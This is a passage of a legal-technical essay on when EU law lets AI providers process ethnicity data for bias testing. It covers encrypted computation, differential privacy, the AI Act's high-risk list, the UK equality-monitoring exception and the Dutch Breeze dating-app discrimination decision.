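The lender avoids some of these problems if it never holds readable ethnicity data. If a trusted third party, such as a statistics office, already holds the data lawfully and runs the test, the lender receives only the results and doesn't need Article 4a. If the lender collects the data and then hands them over, condition (d) bars this unless the third party acts as its processor. Berendsen and Beauxis-Aussalet consider the approach understudied.

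Encrypted joint computation, usually called multi-party computation, lets two organisations calculate a result together without either seeing the other's data. Suppose a minority applicant has the label 1 and a majority applicant 0. For each applicant, a computer draws a random number, gives the lender the sum of that number and the label, and gives the third party the same random number with a minus sign. Neither party can work out the label from its own number, but adding the two numbers gives the label.

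| Approved applicant | Label | Random number | Lender's share | Third party's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 58 | 59 | −58 |
| B | 0 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| C | 1 | 90 | 91 | −90 |
| Total | 2 | | 171 | −169 |

The two organisations exchange only their totals. Since 171 − 169 = 2, they learn that two of the three approved applicants belong to the minority, but not which two. Real systems use much larger random numbers and can handle more than two groups.

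*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a full procedure of this kind, designed with the Spanish job platform InfoJobs. After applying for a job, candidates move to the third party's page, where they may enter sensitive data. The third party splits the answer into two shares, sends one to the hiring company and deletes the original. It also creates shares for candidates who decline, so the company can't tell who answered.

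In a test on synthetic data, the encrypted results differed from ordinary calculations by about one part in a billion. The platform processed about 1.78 million applications in roughly 46 minutes, which shows that the method is fast enough for regular use. It does not show that the separation works in practice, because InfoJobs used age and gender instead of sensitive data and acted as the third party itself. Building the demonstrator took a data scientist about five months.

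The method fits conditions (b) and (c) well, since no employee of the lender can look up an applicant's ethnicity. Its fit with condition (d) depends on who collects the data. The third party briefly has access to each answer, because it sees the answer before splitting it. He and colleagues avoid the issue by relying on consent, which candidates give to the third party and not to the employer. They designed the procedure for monitoring systems in use, which they read Article 10(5) as excluding. A lender that relied on Article 4a could have the applicant's own browser split the answer, so that neither organisation ever saw it. The protection would also fail if the two organisations colluded, because they could recover every label by combining their shares.

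Encrypted computation adds no noise, so it barely reduces accuracy, even for small groups. But an exact result can reveal someone's ethnicity. If the lender publishes a daily count of approved minority applicants and the count rises from 12 to 13 on a day with one approval, anyone who knows who was approved can infer that person's ethnicity. The lender would have to withhold results for small groups and update its published figures less often.

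People also have to be willing to take part. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe. The respondents trusted research centres more than commercial companies, and preferred anonymisation with split storage to anonymisation alone. They prioritised privacy when ranking factors directly, but responded more to the fairness aim and to payment in simulated choices. A lender that relied only on what people say about privacy might therefore misjudge who will take part.

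### Adding noise to the results

Differential privacy limits what published results reveal about any one person. Before releasing a count, the lender adds a small random number to it, positive or negative, which makes it hard to tell whether a particular person is in the data. A parameter called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Including or leaving out one person can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 for ε = 0.5 and 1.05 for ε = 0.05. A smaller ε protects people better but requires larger random numbers.

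The common Laplace method adds noise to each count with a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, however large the group is. That is about 2.8 people for ε = 0.5 and 28 for ε = 0.05. For a minority with an approval rate of 45%, the approximate standard errors in that rate, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Minority applicants in the test | Error from sampling | Extra error, ε = 0.5 | Extra error, ε = 0.05 |
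| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 21 |
| 25 | 9.9 | 8.0 | No usable result |

In the lender's test with 96 minority applicants, noise at ε = 0.5 would increase the margin of error for the gap only from about 10.5 to 11.3 points. The margin for a separate figure for 25 minority women would grow much more, though that figure was already too imprecise to be much use.

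Zaccour and colleagues found a similar pattern in their simulations. In one, an auditor who received only noisy counts looked for a large racial gap in predictions about people on parole. The table gives the share of results that fell within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the full, noise-free data.

| People in the test | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7,750 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
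| 5,000 | 45% | 97% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 41% | 52% |

The low figures for 1,000 people are partly due to the smaller sample, which is less precise even without noise. Zaccour and colleagues still consider ε = 0.5 acceptable at that size, because the auditor would rarely be wrong about whether a gap existed and whom it harmed. But these sample sizes include everyone in the test, and more than half of the people in the parole data were Black. In the health insurance data, where the smaller group made up about a fifth, only 8% of the results for 1,000 people fell within the interval at ε = 0.5.

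Differential privacy of this kind protects only the results. The lender still holds everyone's ethnicity in readable form, so it must meet conditions (b), (c) and (e) by other means. The noise is most useful for condition (d), because it makes the results safer to share with an outside auditor or a deployer. The lender could also add the noise within an encrypted computation, before either organisation sees the result.

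### What happens if a condition fails

Article 4a applies only if the lender meets every condition. Otherwise, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies, even if the lender only wanted to prevent discrimination. The maximum fine under Article 83 GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The data protection authority can also order the lender to stop the test or erase the data, and applicants can claim compensation for damage. Member states decide whether public bodies such as DUO can be fined.

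How much of the test becomes unlawful probably depends on which condition the lender breached. If it never pseudonymised the data, it had no valid exception from the start. If its only breach was deleting the data three months late, those three months of storage are unlawful, but it is hard to see why the completed test would be.

It is less clear whether a break-in breaches condition (d). The GDPR requires only security appropriate to the risk, whereas condition (d) is worded as an absolute ban on access by others. Van Bekkum presumes that the other safeguards must guarantee that outsiders cannot get in. On a literal reading, a lender with excellent security would lose the exception if a hacker got in. A court might well read condition (d) as a ban on giving others access, and judge the lender's security under conditions (b) and (c).

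Providers of high-risk systems may also face a fine under the AI Act. Article 10, which does not apply yet, includes the conditions in Article 4a(1) in its quality criteria for training, validation and testing data. A provider that breaks those criteria risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. For systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose fines at this level for a breach of any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 4a.

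## Why the permission stopped at the high-risk list

A dating company willing to meet all six conditions still could not have used Article 10(5), because its matching system was not high-risk. Article 6 of the AI Act sets the test for high-risk status. The most detailed guide to that test is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission's website still presents the text as a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

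### The two routes to high-risk status

The first way a system can count as high-risk is through product safety law. It must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to check the product before sale. Annex I covers products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Software that diagnoses skin cancer will usually be high-risk for this reason, so its developer could have used Article 10(5) to check whether it misses more cases in patients with dark skin.

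Some high-risk systems had no access to the permission. For the products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, and Article 10 was never one of them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus changed the list of provisions but still applied only those on the list directly. A carmaker whose pedestrian detection missed people with dark skin more often would therefore have had a high-risk system but no permission under Article 10(5), unless the EU wrote a similar rule into its car legislation.

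The second route, through Annex III, matters more for decisions about people. The annex names eight areas and lists specific uses within each. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its use is listed. Most of the examples in the table come from the European Commission.

| Area in Annex III | A high-risk use | A similar use that is not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometrics | Inferring early signs of disease from a patient's gait | Estimating a customer's age from her face |
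| Critical infrastructure | A safety component in the electricity supply | Analysing traffic flows without controlling traffic |
| Education | Deciding whom a school admits | Sorting applications by grade level |
| Employment | Ranking job candidates | Advertising a company as a good employer |
| Essential services | Scoring mortgage applicants | Scoring applicants for a holiday loan |
| Law enforcement | Assessing someone's risk of becoming a crime victim | An accounting firm's search for money laundering |
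| Migration | Assessing the risk posed by someone who wants to enter | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Influencing how people vote | Planning the logistics of an election campaign |

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A bank's credit-scoring system is still high-risk if a loan officer takes the final decision. A provider cannot avoid that status merely by adding a line to its terms of service. If it markets a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission will treat high-risk uses as intended unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently in all its materials.

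A dating company that wanted the permission could not have volunteered for high-risk status, because the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and does not include matching people for dates.

### The exemptions, and why profiling rules them out

A system with a use on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), if it does not materially influence decisions. The provider judges this itself, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. It has to show that the system does at least one of four things:

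- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them;
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions that a benefits official needs.

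None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her health, reliability or economic situation. A mortgage model does this, as do most systems that a developer would want to test for ethnic bias, because they score or rank people. The profiling rule therefore kept many providers eligible to use Article 10(5) and subject to all the duties of high-risk status.

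A provider that did qualify for an exemption lost the permission along with the duties. For example, the European Commission considers software exempt if it extracts information from CVs and puts it in a database for recruiters. Suppose such software misreads foreign diplomas more often than domestic ones. Recruiters who search the database would overlook some qualified migrants, even though the software never ranked anyone. Its developer could not have used Article 10(5) to detect this bias.

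### Similar systems on either side of the line

In lending, the distinctions can be fine. A model that scores mortgage applicants is high-risk because the European Commission counts mortgages among the "essential private services". Loans for leisure and travel, and premium credit cards, are not included. A bank could train one model for mortgages and another for holiday loans on the same customers, and find that postcode played the same suspicious role in both. Article 10(5) would permit it to use sensitive data to investigate only the mortgage model. If the bank intended a single model for both purposes, that model would be high-risk.

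A court could reasonably reject this reading of the Act and decide that a holiday loan belongs on the list too. The listed use is evaluating people's creditworthiness, with no distinction between types of loan, and the word "essential" appears only in the name of the area.

Other parts of the draft leave out decisions that can harm a minority. A system that only sets interest rates is not high-risk, even if it uses a credit score as an input. If a bank approved both groups at the same rate but charged minority borrowers more, the serious problem could therefore be in a system outside the list. The list also excludes a system that assesses a business owner because she backs her company's loan. In insurance, it covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not for car or home policies.

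The high-risk list similarly covers only some advertising systems. A system that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is high-risk, because people can't apply for a vacancy they never hear about, but one that chooses who sees an advertisement for shoes is not. The European Commission also considers a system that recommends vacancies to jobseekers high-risk if an employment agency uses it, but not if the jobseeker runs it herself, although both might hide the better-paid jobs from the same ethnic group.

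The closest comparison with a dating app is a platform where consumers look for a handyman or cleaner. The system that ranks these workers is high-risk because their income depends on it. A dating app also ranks people and decides whom to show to whom, possibly with much the same software. If either system ranks members of a minority lower without good reason, users will choose them less often. Only the company behind the work platform could have used Article 10(5) to look for this bias.

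Discrimination law applies whether or not the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk. The Racial Equality Directive covers services available to the public, which include holiday loans, car insurance and web shops as well as mortgages. A company could therefore be liable for indirect discrimination by a system that the AI Act barely regulates. The Dutch dating app Breeze, the subject of the next section, brought this problem before the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

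### When a dating app could become high-risk

A dating app could still fall within the high-risk list if it analysed its users' bodies or voices. Annex III includes biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by a sensitive trait inferred from biometric data such as facial features or gait. An app that estimated users' ethnic origins from their photographs might qualify.

There is little room for this, because Article 5 already bans inferring race or sexual orientation this way. The European Commission concludes that the high-risk category mainly concerns ethnic origin, health and genetic data. The app would then rely on the same risky distinction between race and ethnic origin as the bank that classifies passport photographs.

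Common features of dating apps do not count as high-risk biometric categorisation. An app that estimates age from a selfie to keep minors out is not high-risk on this ground, because age is not sensitive data. An app that asks users to state their ethnicity, or infers it from their profile text, does not use biometric data. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

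Emotion recognition is the more plausible reason a dating app would count as high-risk. An app might analyse voices and faces during a video date to estimate whether two people like each other, and use the result to suggest further matches. Inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data is a high-risk use, and the Commission mentions AI companions that analyse voice or video calls as a possible case. Detecting a smile is not enough unless the system also infers what the person feels.

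Even then, the company would have needed to know which part of its app was high-risk. The Commission treats connected components as one system when they jointly influence a decision, but leaves out parts that are separate. If the emotion scores fed into the matching, the company could probably have tested the whole matching system under Article 10(5). If the scores only appeared on the user's screen after a call, the permission would have covered the emotion feature but not the matching. It is odd that a privacy rule could have let a company gain the right to check its matches for ethnic bias by first analysing its users' faces.

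In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) identified a related exclusion in the Commission's original proposal. Its ban on manipulative systems did not cover harm that arises from the interaction between a system and its users, such as discriminatory ratings and recommendations on dating apps. Zuiderveen Borgesius and van Bekkum later used the dating app example in their IAPP article to show who could not rely on Article 10(5).

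### Why the permission followed the duty

The limit made legal sense because the permission served the duty of providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The preamble to the later Omnibus describes the permission as "linked to the obligation" on these providers. Other providers had no such obligation under the AI Act.

The link also helped to justify the exception under data protection law, which requires measures to be proportionate and to have a precisely defined aim. A statutory duty to look for certain biases provides such an aim and is evidence that the legislature considers it important. High-risk providers also have to document their systems and answer to a market surveillance authority, so someone could have noticed misuse.

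This logic explains why high-risk providers needed the permission, but it doesn't explain why everyone else was denied it. A dating company has no duty to examine its data, but it does have a duty not to discriminate, which it can't reliably meet without some similar examination. The GDPR also doesn't require an exception to rest on a duty to test. When the EU extended the permission in 2026, it expressly created no obligation for the organisations it added.

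The list was also an imperfect guide to the public interest. The European Union itself gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences, where bias can keep certain groups from using public services. The use listed in Annex III is narrower, since it concerns essential benefits and services.

### Why Article 7 was a poor remedy

The obvious way to extend the permission was to lengthen the high-risk list. Article 7 lets the Commission do this by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must also review the list every year.

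Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list, but only within the eight existing areas. The Commission could perhaps have added car insurance under essential services, but dating belongs to none of the areas, so the legislature would have had to amend the Act to include it. A new use must also pose at least as great a risk as those already on the list. One criterion is how far people depend on the outcome and whether they can avoid it, which weighs against adding dating apps because users can delete them. Another is whether the system processes sensitive data, which weighs in favour because dating apps often hold data on their users' sexual orientation.

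Even a successful addition to the high-risk list would have been a heavy-handed solution. A small dating company that wanted to run one bias test would have had to take on all the duties of a high-risk provider, and so would its competitors, whether or not they wanted to test. Deployers still would not have gained the permission. Each new type of service would have needed its own addition, so the permission would have arrived years after somebody first suspected a bias.

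A separate exception for bias testing avoids these problems, but there were serious arguments for limiting it to the high-risk list.

### The case for a narrow exception

The simplest argument for stopping at the high-risk list is that it limits how many organisations hold sensitive data. In their article for the IAPP, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list the dangers of an exception, including that stored data can leak and lead to further stigmatisation and discrimination. These dangers grow with every organisation that collects ethnicity data. If one holder in a hundred has a breach each year, 500 holders will have about five breaches a year and 50,000 holders will have about 500. Limiting the list to important decisions confines the risk to cases where the benefit is large.

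This is a good argument for safeguards, but data sets are not all equally dangerous. A pseudonymised sample of 960 people that the company deletes after the test is much less dangerous than a permanent register of all its users. Many companies outside the list also hold sensitive data already. A dating app for gay men holds data on every user that could endanger some of them, and it normally relies on their consent to process it. Adding ethnicity for a small sample would increase the risk only slightly.

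The risk of misuse is harder to dismiss. A company could claim to be testing for bias while it builds advertising profiles, or use an inconclusive test to present its system as fair. An ordinary app attracts less scrutiny than a high-risk system, which has technical documentation that an authority can inspect. The conditions in Article 10(5) forbid such re-use, but they do little to protect users if nobody enforces them. Data protection authorities would have to check far more organisations with their existing staff, so their caution about the 2026 extension is understandable. According to the National Law Review, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted the extension to have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

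Collecting the data may also have a chilling effect. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice observed that storing data about people's communications without telling them could make them feel they were under constant surveillance. Someone asked to state her religion to a web shop might go elsewhere or lie, and people from groups with a history of persecution have the most reason to do so. A company can reduce this effect by asking only a sample of users and explaining the purpose, and nobody has to answer. But some users will be uneasy however well the company explains the test, and that is a drawback even if no data ever leak.

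The last objection is that the methods are immature. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that access to sensitive data does not guarantee a non-discriminatory system, and the mixed results of reweighing support their point. A society might give up privacy and get little fairness in return. Yet measuring a gap is much easier than correcting one, and a company that finds a gap can drop a variable or withdraw the system without any advanced method. The objection also applies equally to mortgage models, so it is a reason to doubt the whole exception but does not justify limiting it to high-risk systems.

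### The case for a wider exception

The main argument against limiting the permission to the list is that discrimination outside it would remain unmeasured. Consent is only a partial way around the ban, and the users of a dating app are badly placed to notice a problem themselves. Unlike rejected mortgage applicants, who at least receive a rejection, they don't know who never saw their profiles and may conclude that nobody was interested.

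Defenders of the narrow version can reply that the harm is smaller, because losing a few dates is less serious than losing a house and a disappointed user can switch to another app. Any single lost match is a small harm, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn, in their criticism of the manipulation ban, that harm can accumulate without any one event seeming serious. An app that gives a minority slightly less exposure thousands of times a day may affect whom many people meet. Switching also helps little if other apps were trained on data from similar users and have the same bias.

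Another argument is that a company that cannot lawfully collect ethnicity data has a convenient explanation for not knowing whether it discriminates. It is still liable if it does, but someone has to bring a case. Under the Racial Equality Directive, the claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the company has to disprove it, and an individual can rarely do that without data on other users. The ban can therefore protect a company that discriminates, while a competitor that wants to find and fix its own bias has no lawful way to do so.

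A permission does not remove the incentive to avoid testing, because it does not require anyone to test. A company that measures a gap creates a document that a claimant may later use in court, so its lawyers may advise it not to test. The companies that use a wider exception could be mostly those with the least to hide. Still, a company that was free to test would find it harder to cite the GDPR as its reason for refusing to disclose information. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a refusal to disclose any information may count towards a presumption of discrimination.

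The arguments for a wider exception seem stronger overall, provided that the safeguards stay the same. Breaches and misuse are real dangers, but their size depends on how much sensitive data a company collects and how it stores that data, which the six conditions already address. The high-risk list addresses these dangers only indirectly, by limiting who may collect the data according to the product's purpose. A large bank's mortgage department therefore qualifies, but its car insurance subsidiary does not. The weakness of a wider exception is enforcement, and if there are too few inspectors, the sceptics could well be right.

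### The wider rule in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom already had a wider exception in its Data Protection Act 2018. Schedule 1 allows organisations to process certain sensitive data when necessary to check or keep under review whether different groups receive equal opportunity or treatment. The provision is not specific to AI. An employer can use it to survey its staff, and a dating company to compare how often its app shows users of different ethnic origins.

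| | Article 10(5) of the AI Act | UK Data Protection Act 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could use it | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Any organisation |
| Which data | All sensitive data | Ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation |
| For what | Detecting and correcting bias in the system | Checking whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment |
| Continuous monitoring | Probably not | Yes, since organisations may keep equality "under review" |
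| Trying other data first | An express condition | Only as part of the general test of necessity |
| Sharing with others | Banned | Allowed under the ordinary data protection rules |

The UK rule is narrower than Article 10(5) in some ways. It doesn't cover political opinions, trade union membership or genetic data. An organisation can't rely on it to take measures or make decisions about a particular person, so a lender could not use it to apply a separate cut-off score to each minority applicant. The rule also doesn't apply if the processing is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and anyone can stop the use of their data by giving written notice.

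It is less clear whether the UK rule covers correction. Its purpose is to find out whether equality exists, with a view to promoting or maintaining it. Comparing approval rates clearly fits that purpose, as does choosing between finished models by the size of the gap in those rates. Reweighing uses each person's ethnicity to train a new model, which goes further than keeping equality under review, although a developer could argue that it promotes equality. Article 10(5) expressly named correction, so a high-risk provider in the EU would have found reweighing easier to justify than a British one.

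The written notice raises the same statistical problem as an objection under the GDPR. A British dating company still has to obtain the data, and its users can decline to answer. The law only ensures that, if enough of them answer, the company may use their answers.

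## The case of the Breeze dating app

Graduates of Delft University of Technology founded the Dutch dating app Breeze in 2020. The company later suspected that its matching algorithm put users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins at a disadvantage, and it asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) what it could do about this. In decision 2023-82, published on 6 September 2023, the Institute answered that Breeze was not only allowed but required to prevent the disadvantage. Breeze needed ethnicity data to measure the disadvantage, but it had none and did not clearly have the right to collect any.

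### What Breeze suspected and what it knew

About 30,000 people used Breeze each month at the time. The app shows each user only a handful of profiles a day. When two users like each other, it charges them for the match and asks them to pick a time and a venue, such as a bar, without chatting first. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) point out in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* that Breeze's users can't keep rejecting profiles until they find someone who appeals to them, as people can on an app such as Tinder. The algorithm therefore largely decides whom they might meet.

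Breeze had two reasons for its suspicion. In a survey, some users complained that the people the app suggested were not ethnically diverse enough. The company also examined the app itself and concluded that it probably showed dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. ("Dark-skinned users" is de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's shorthand for the Institute's longer phrase, users with a dark skin colour or non-Dutch origin.)

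This conclusion was an inference, because Breeze does not ask users about their ethnicity. It has their photographs but does not give them to the matching algorithm, which uses profile text and the record of who liked whom. Breeze told the Institute that it did not know exactly how the algorithm, which is self-learning, calculated its results.

According to Global Dating Insights' *Breeze Looks to Fix its Discriminatory AI*, Thomas Crul, the Breeze data analyst who discovered the problem, explained on LinkedIn that measures to even out the outcomes might count as an unlawful "preferential policy". Breeze therefore asked the Institute whether it could adapt the algorithm to promote diversity, and how far it could raise dark-skinned users' chances. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, lists the lawful use of personal data for such corrections as another issue before the Institute.

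### How a small difference in likes can grow

According to van Bekkum, Breeze used collaborative filtering, a technique that recommends people based on likes from similar users.

1. The app records which profiles each user likes and rejects.
2. It looks for users with similar records. If Anna and Sophie have liked many of the same men, it treats their tastes as similar.
3. If Sophie liked Daan and Anna has not seen him yet, the app estimates a high chance that Anna will like him too.
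4. It makes the same estimate in the other direction, from the likes of men who resemble Daan.
5. It combines the two into a "match percentage", the chance that both will like each other. If Anna has a 40% chance of liking Daan and he independently has a 30% chance of liking her, their match percentage is 12%.
6. It favours profiles with a high match percentage when it chooses whom to show to Anna.

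None of these steps requires data on anyone's ethnicity. But if women with a record like Anna's have rarely liked men of Moroccan origin, the app will rarely show her such men, even if she would have liked them.

Breeze assumed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group. Neither the company nor the Institute cited research on this, but de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius found support for it in American studies and in a European one by the sociologists Potârcă and Mills. Potârcă and Mills also found that dark-skinned people were more likely to state a preference for light-skinned people than for other groups outside their own.

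Preferences of this kind harm the smaller group even if both groups favour their own equally. Suppose that three-quarters of an app's users are light-skinned and the rest are dark-skinned, and that all users like 21% of the profiles from their own group and 17% of those from the other. If the app shows profiles to a cross-section of users, a light-skinned person's profile gets a like 20% of the time (0.75 × 21% + 0.25 × 17%) and a dark-skinned person's 18% of the time.

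That modest difference can grow. Suppose the app has 100 profiles from each group and 2,000 showings a week to divide between the groups. It splits the showings equally in the first week, then in proportion to the likes each group received the week before.

| Week | Showings, light-skinned | Showings, dark-skinned | Likes, light-skinned | Likes, dark-skinned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 180 |
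| 2 | 1,053 | 947 | 211 | 171 |
| 3 | 1,105 | 895 | 221 | 161 |
| 5 | 1,208 | 792 | 242 | 143 |
| 10 | 1,442 | 558 | 288 | 101 |

By the tenth week, the app shows light-skinned users 2.6 times as often as dark-skinned users, although viewers are still only 1.11 times as likely to like them. Dark-skinned users receive fewer likes because fewer people see them, and the app then shows them even less because they have fewer likes.

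The growth occurs because this app counts likes without adjusting for how often it showed each profile. If it divided likes by showings, the rates would be 20% and 18% every week, and a split in proportion to those rates would stay at 1,053 to 947. The app would then reproduce its users' preferences without amplifying them. An app that always put the profiles with the highest rates first could do worse than the one in the table, because with only a handful of places a day, profiles with an 18% rate might never get one.

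Breeze did not disclose how strongly its algorithm favours high match percentages, so it is unknown which of these comes closest to its system. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it plausible that the algorithm had "popularity bias", meaning it recommended popular people more often than their popularity warranted. This is a well-known fault of recommendation systems, and Breeze gave no sign of having done anything to counter it.

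### What the Institute decided

The Institute first had to establish that discrimination law applied. People may legally prefer a particular ethnicity when they choose a date, but the Dutch Equal Treatment Act, which largely follows the EU directives, forbids companies to discriminate when they offer goods or services. Anyone can join Breeze, and users pay only when they go on a date, so it was not obvious that the company denied anyone a service. The Institute reasoned that Breeze actively helps bring people together, and that an app that works worse for dark-skinned users gives them less access to what it offers. This broad reading fits *CHEZ* (2015), in which the Court of Justice held that the scope of the Racial Equality Directive "cannot be defined restrictively".

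The Institute found no direct discrimination, since the algorithm receives neither ethnicity data nor photographs. It did find indirect discrimination, because Breeze's users were mostly light-skinned, they probably preferred people like themselves, and the algorithm favoured people with a high match percentage, so it would show dark-skinned users less often. The Institute accepted these assumptions from Breeze without supporting statistics. It added that users are allowed to have preferences but that Breeze is not allowed to amplify them.

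Breeze had not tried to justify the difference, and the Institute concluded that the company had to remove it or prevent it in future. According to the decision's official title, Breeze does not discriminate if it takes measures to prevent the disadvantage. On the second question, the Institute held that such measures are not preferential treatment, because the app would then introduce dark-skinned users only as often as everyone else.

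The decision resembles a court judgment but is advisory. The Institute can't fine Breeze for ignoring it, and a court could reach a different conclusion if a user sued. The "must" in the decision is the Institute's view of what the Equal Treatment Act requires, and the Act binds Breeze regardless of the decision.

A court would probably also want more evidence. Breeze brought the case itself, so no opponent tested its assumptions, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius stress that only a statistical analysis could establish a disadvantage in the legal sense. Two later cases before the Institute show that such evidence can matter a great deal. In October 2023 it ruled on a complaint by a dark-skinned student that exam software at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam had not properly recognised her face. The university rebutted the presumption of discrimination by proving that the software had disadvantaged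 her no more than light-skinned students. In 2025 the Institute found that Facebook discriminated indirectly against women, after research showed that it displayed advertisements for jobs such as receptionist mainly to women and for jobs such as mechanic mainly to men. Gender is not sensitive data, so the ban in Article 9 GDPR did not prevent that comparison. Breeze had no comparable figures, for or against itself.

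### Whether Breeze could have justified the difference

Indirect discrimination is lawful if it has an objective justification, and de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think that Breeze might have had one. Breeze would first need a legitimate aim. The Court of Justice has rejected purely economic aims, but finding people suitable partners is not purely economic. The algorithm must also be an appropriate means of achieving that aim, which Breeze could show if the algorithm produces clearly more matches than random suggestions.

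The hardest requirement to meet is that the algorithm is necessary, because Breeze would have to show that no workable alternative does less harm to dark-skinned users. Dating companies keep their algorithms secret and researchers have published little about them, so Breeze would have few alternatives to compare. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that meeting this requirement could depend partly on whether the company had investigated other options as well as it could.

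This defence is more convincing for an algorithm that reproduces preferences than for one that amplifies them. Predicting whom Anna will like helps her find a partner, but showing her the same popular men as everyone else helps less, since she may be looking for someone who suits her in particular. A company that can't measure the harm to dark-skinned users will also struggle to argue that the harm is proportionate.

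### What equal treatment means on a dating app

The Institute compared how often the app shows each group, which computer scientists call exposure. The simplest standard would be equal exposure on average, or 1,000 showings for each group in the invented example. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius find this a natural fit for dating, where dark-skinned and light-skinned users have an equal right to attention, but they warn that it may make recommendations less accurate, so that everyone waits longer for a match. They add that a difference in exposure may have a harmless cause. If the members of one minority usually find a partner on their first date and leave, the app will show them less often than a minority whose members like to date several people, without harming either group.

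The app could allow for this by comparing only users who are equally active. But people whom the app rarely shows may become less active because they get no dates. The comparison would then hide the discrimination it was meant to find.

Another standard would give each group exposure in proportion to its popularity. In the example, this would make the split of 1,053 to 947 fair, but not the later split of 1,442 to 558. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider this standard less suitable for dating because it implies that ethnic groups differ in merit. In its decision, the Institute objected to amplifying preferences but did not make clear whether an app may reproduce them. However, its remark that dark-skinned users should appear as often as others suggests a standard of equal exposure.

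### What Breeze could do without a right to ethnicity data

Breeze therefore had to prevent a difference between ethnic groups that it had no clear permission to measure. Article 10(5) would not have helped, because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. This was a serious obstacle, but Breeze could still ask users for consent, get help from outside organisations, or change the algorithm in ways that don't require knowing anyone's ethnicity.

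Breeze could have sought consent by asking its users to state their ethnicity for a bias test and promising that refusing would have no consequences. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius object that Breeze could not have tested whether the people who answered were representative. That is largely right, but Breeze could have made a partial check, because it knows how often it shows each user to others, including those who decline. If the app showed the people who answered six times a day and the others three times, the sample would clearly be missing users whom the algorithm neglects. Equal averages would be reassuring but would prove little, because Breeze still wouldn't know the ethnic make-up of those who declined. The sample would also leave out people who had already quit the app because it never found them a date.

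Breeze could therefore have made an estimate with its users' consent, and with 30,000 active users it might have been fairly precise. If a tenth of them had answered, Breeze would have had data on 3,000 people. A large gap in that sample would have justified a closer look at the algorithm, but finding no gap would not have shown that the algorithm was unbiased.

Public figures on ethnicity by postcode would have been as unsuitable for Breeze as for the student-grant audit, because young singles on a dating app may differ considerably from their neighbours. Breeze could have got a better answer if Statistics Netherlands had linked the app's user list to its own records and returned only group totals, as it did for the student-grant audit. But that audit concerned a public body, and a private company has no obvious claim to the same service. Breeze would also have had to send the office a list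 of people who use a dating app, leaving out the gender each person wants to date because that can reveal their sexual orientation. Guessing ethnicity from surnames or photographs would not have avoided the ban, since the guesses can themselves be sensitive data.

Breeze could also have changed its algorithm to reduce popularity bias, the technical approach that de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider most promising. If dark-skinned users are disadvantaged because the app favours popular people, limiting that preference helps them without anyone having to record which users are dark-skinned.

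One method, which Pizzato and Silvestrini proposed in 2011, makes every recommendation mutual. If the app shows Daan to Anna, it must also show Anna to Daan. A user who sees five profiles a day then appears to exactly five people, however popular he is. *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (2024), an earlier draft of de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius's article, warned that the algorithm might find no suitable partners for the least popular users and leave them out. The final article notes that the app can prevent this by making a certain number of recommendations to every active user.

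In the invented example, mutual recommendations with a fixed daily number would restore the split of 1,000 to 1,000. Users' preferences would still produce 200 and 180 likes, but the gap would stop growing. The method seems well suited to Breeze, which already limits how many profiles people see. However, the app must show some people to users who are unlikely to be interested.

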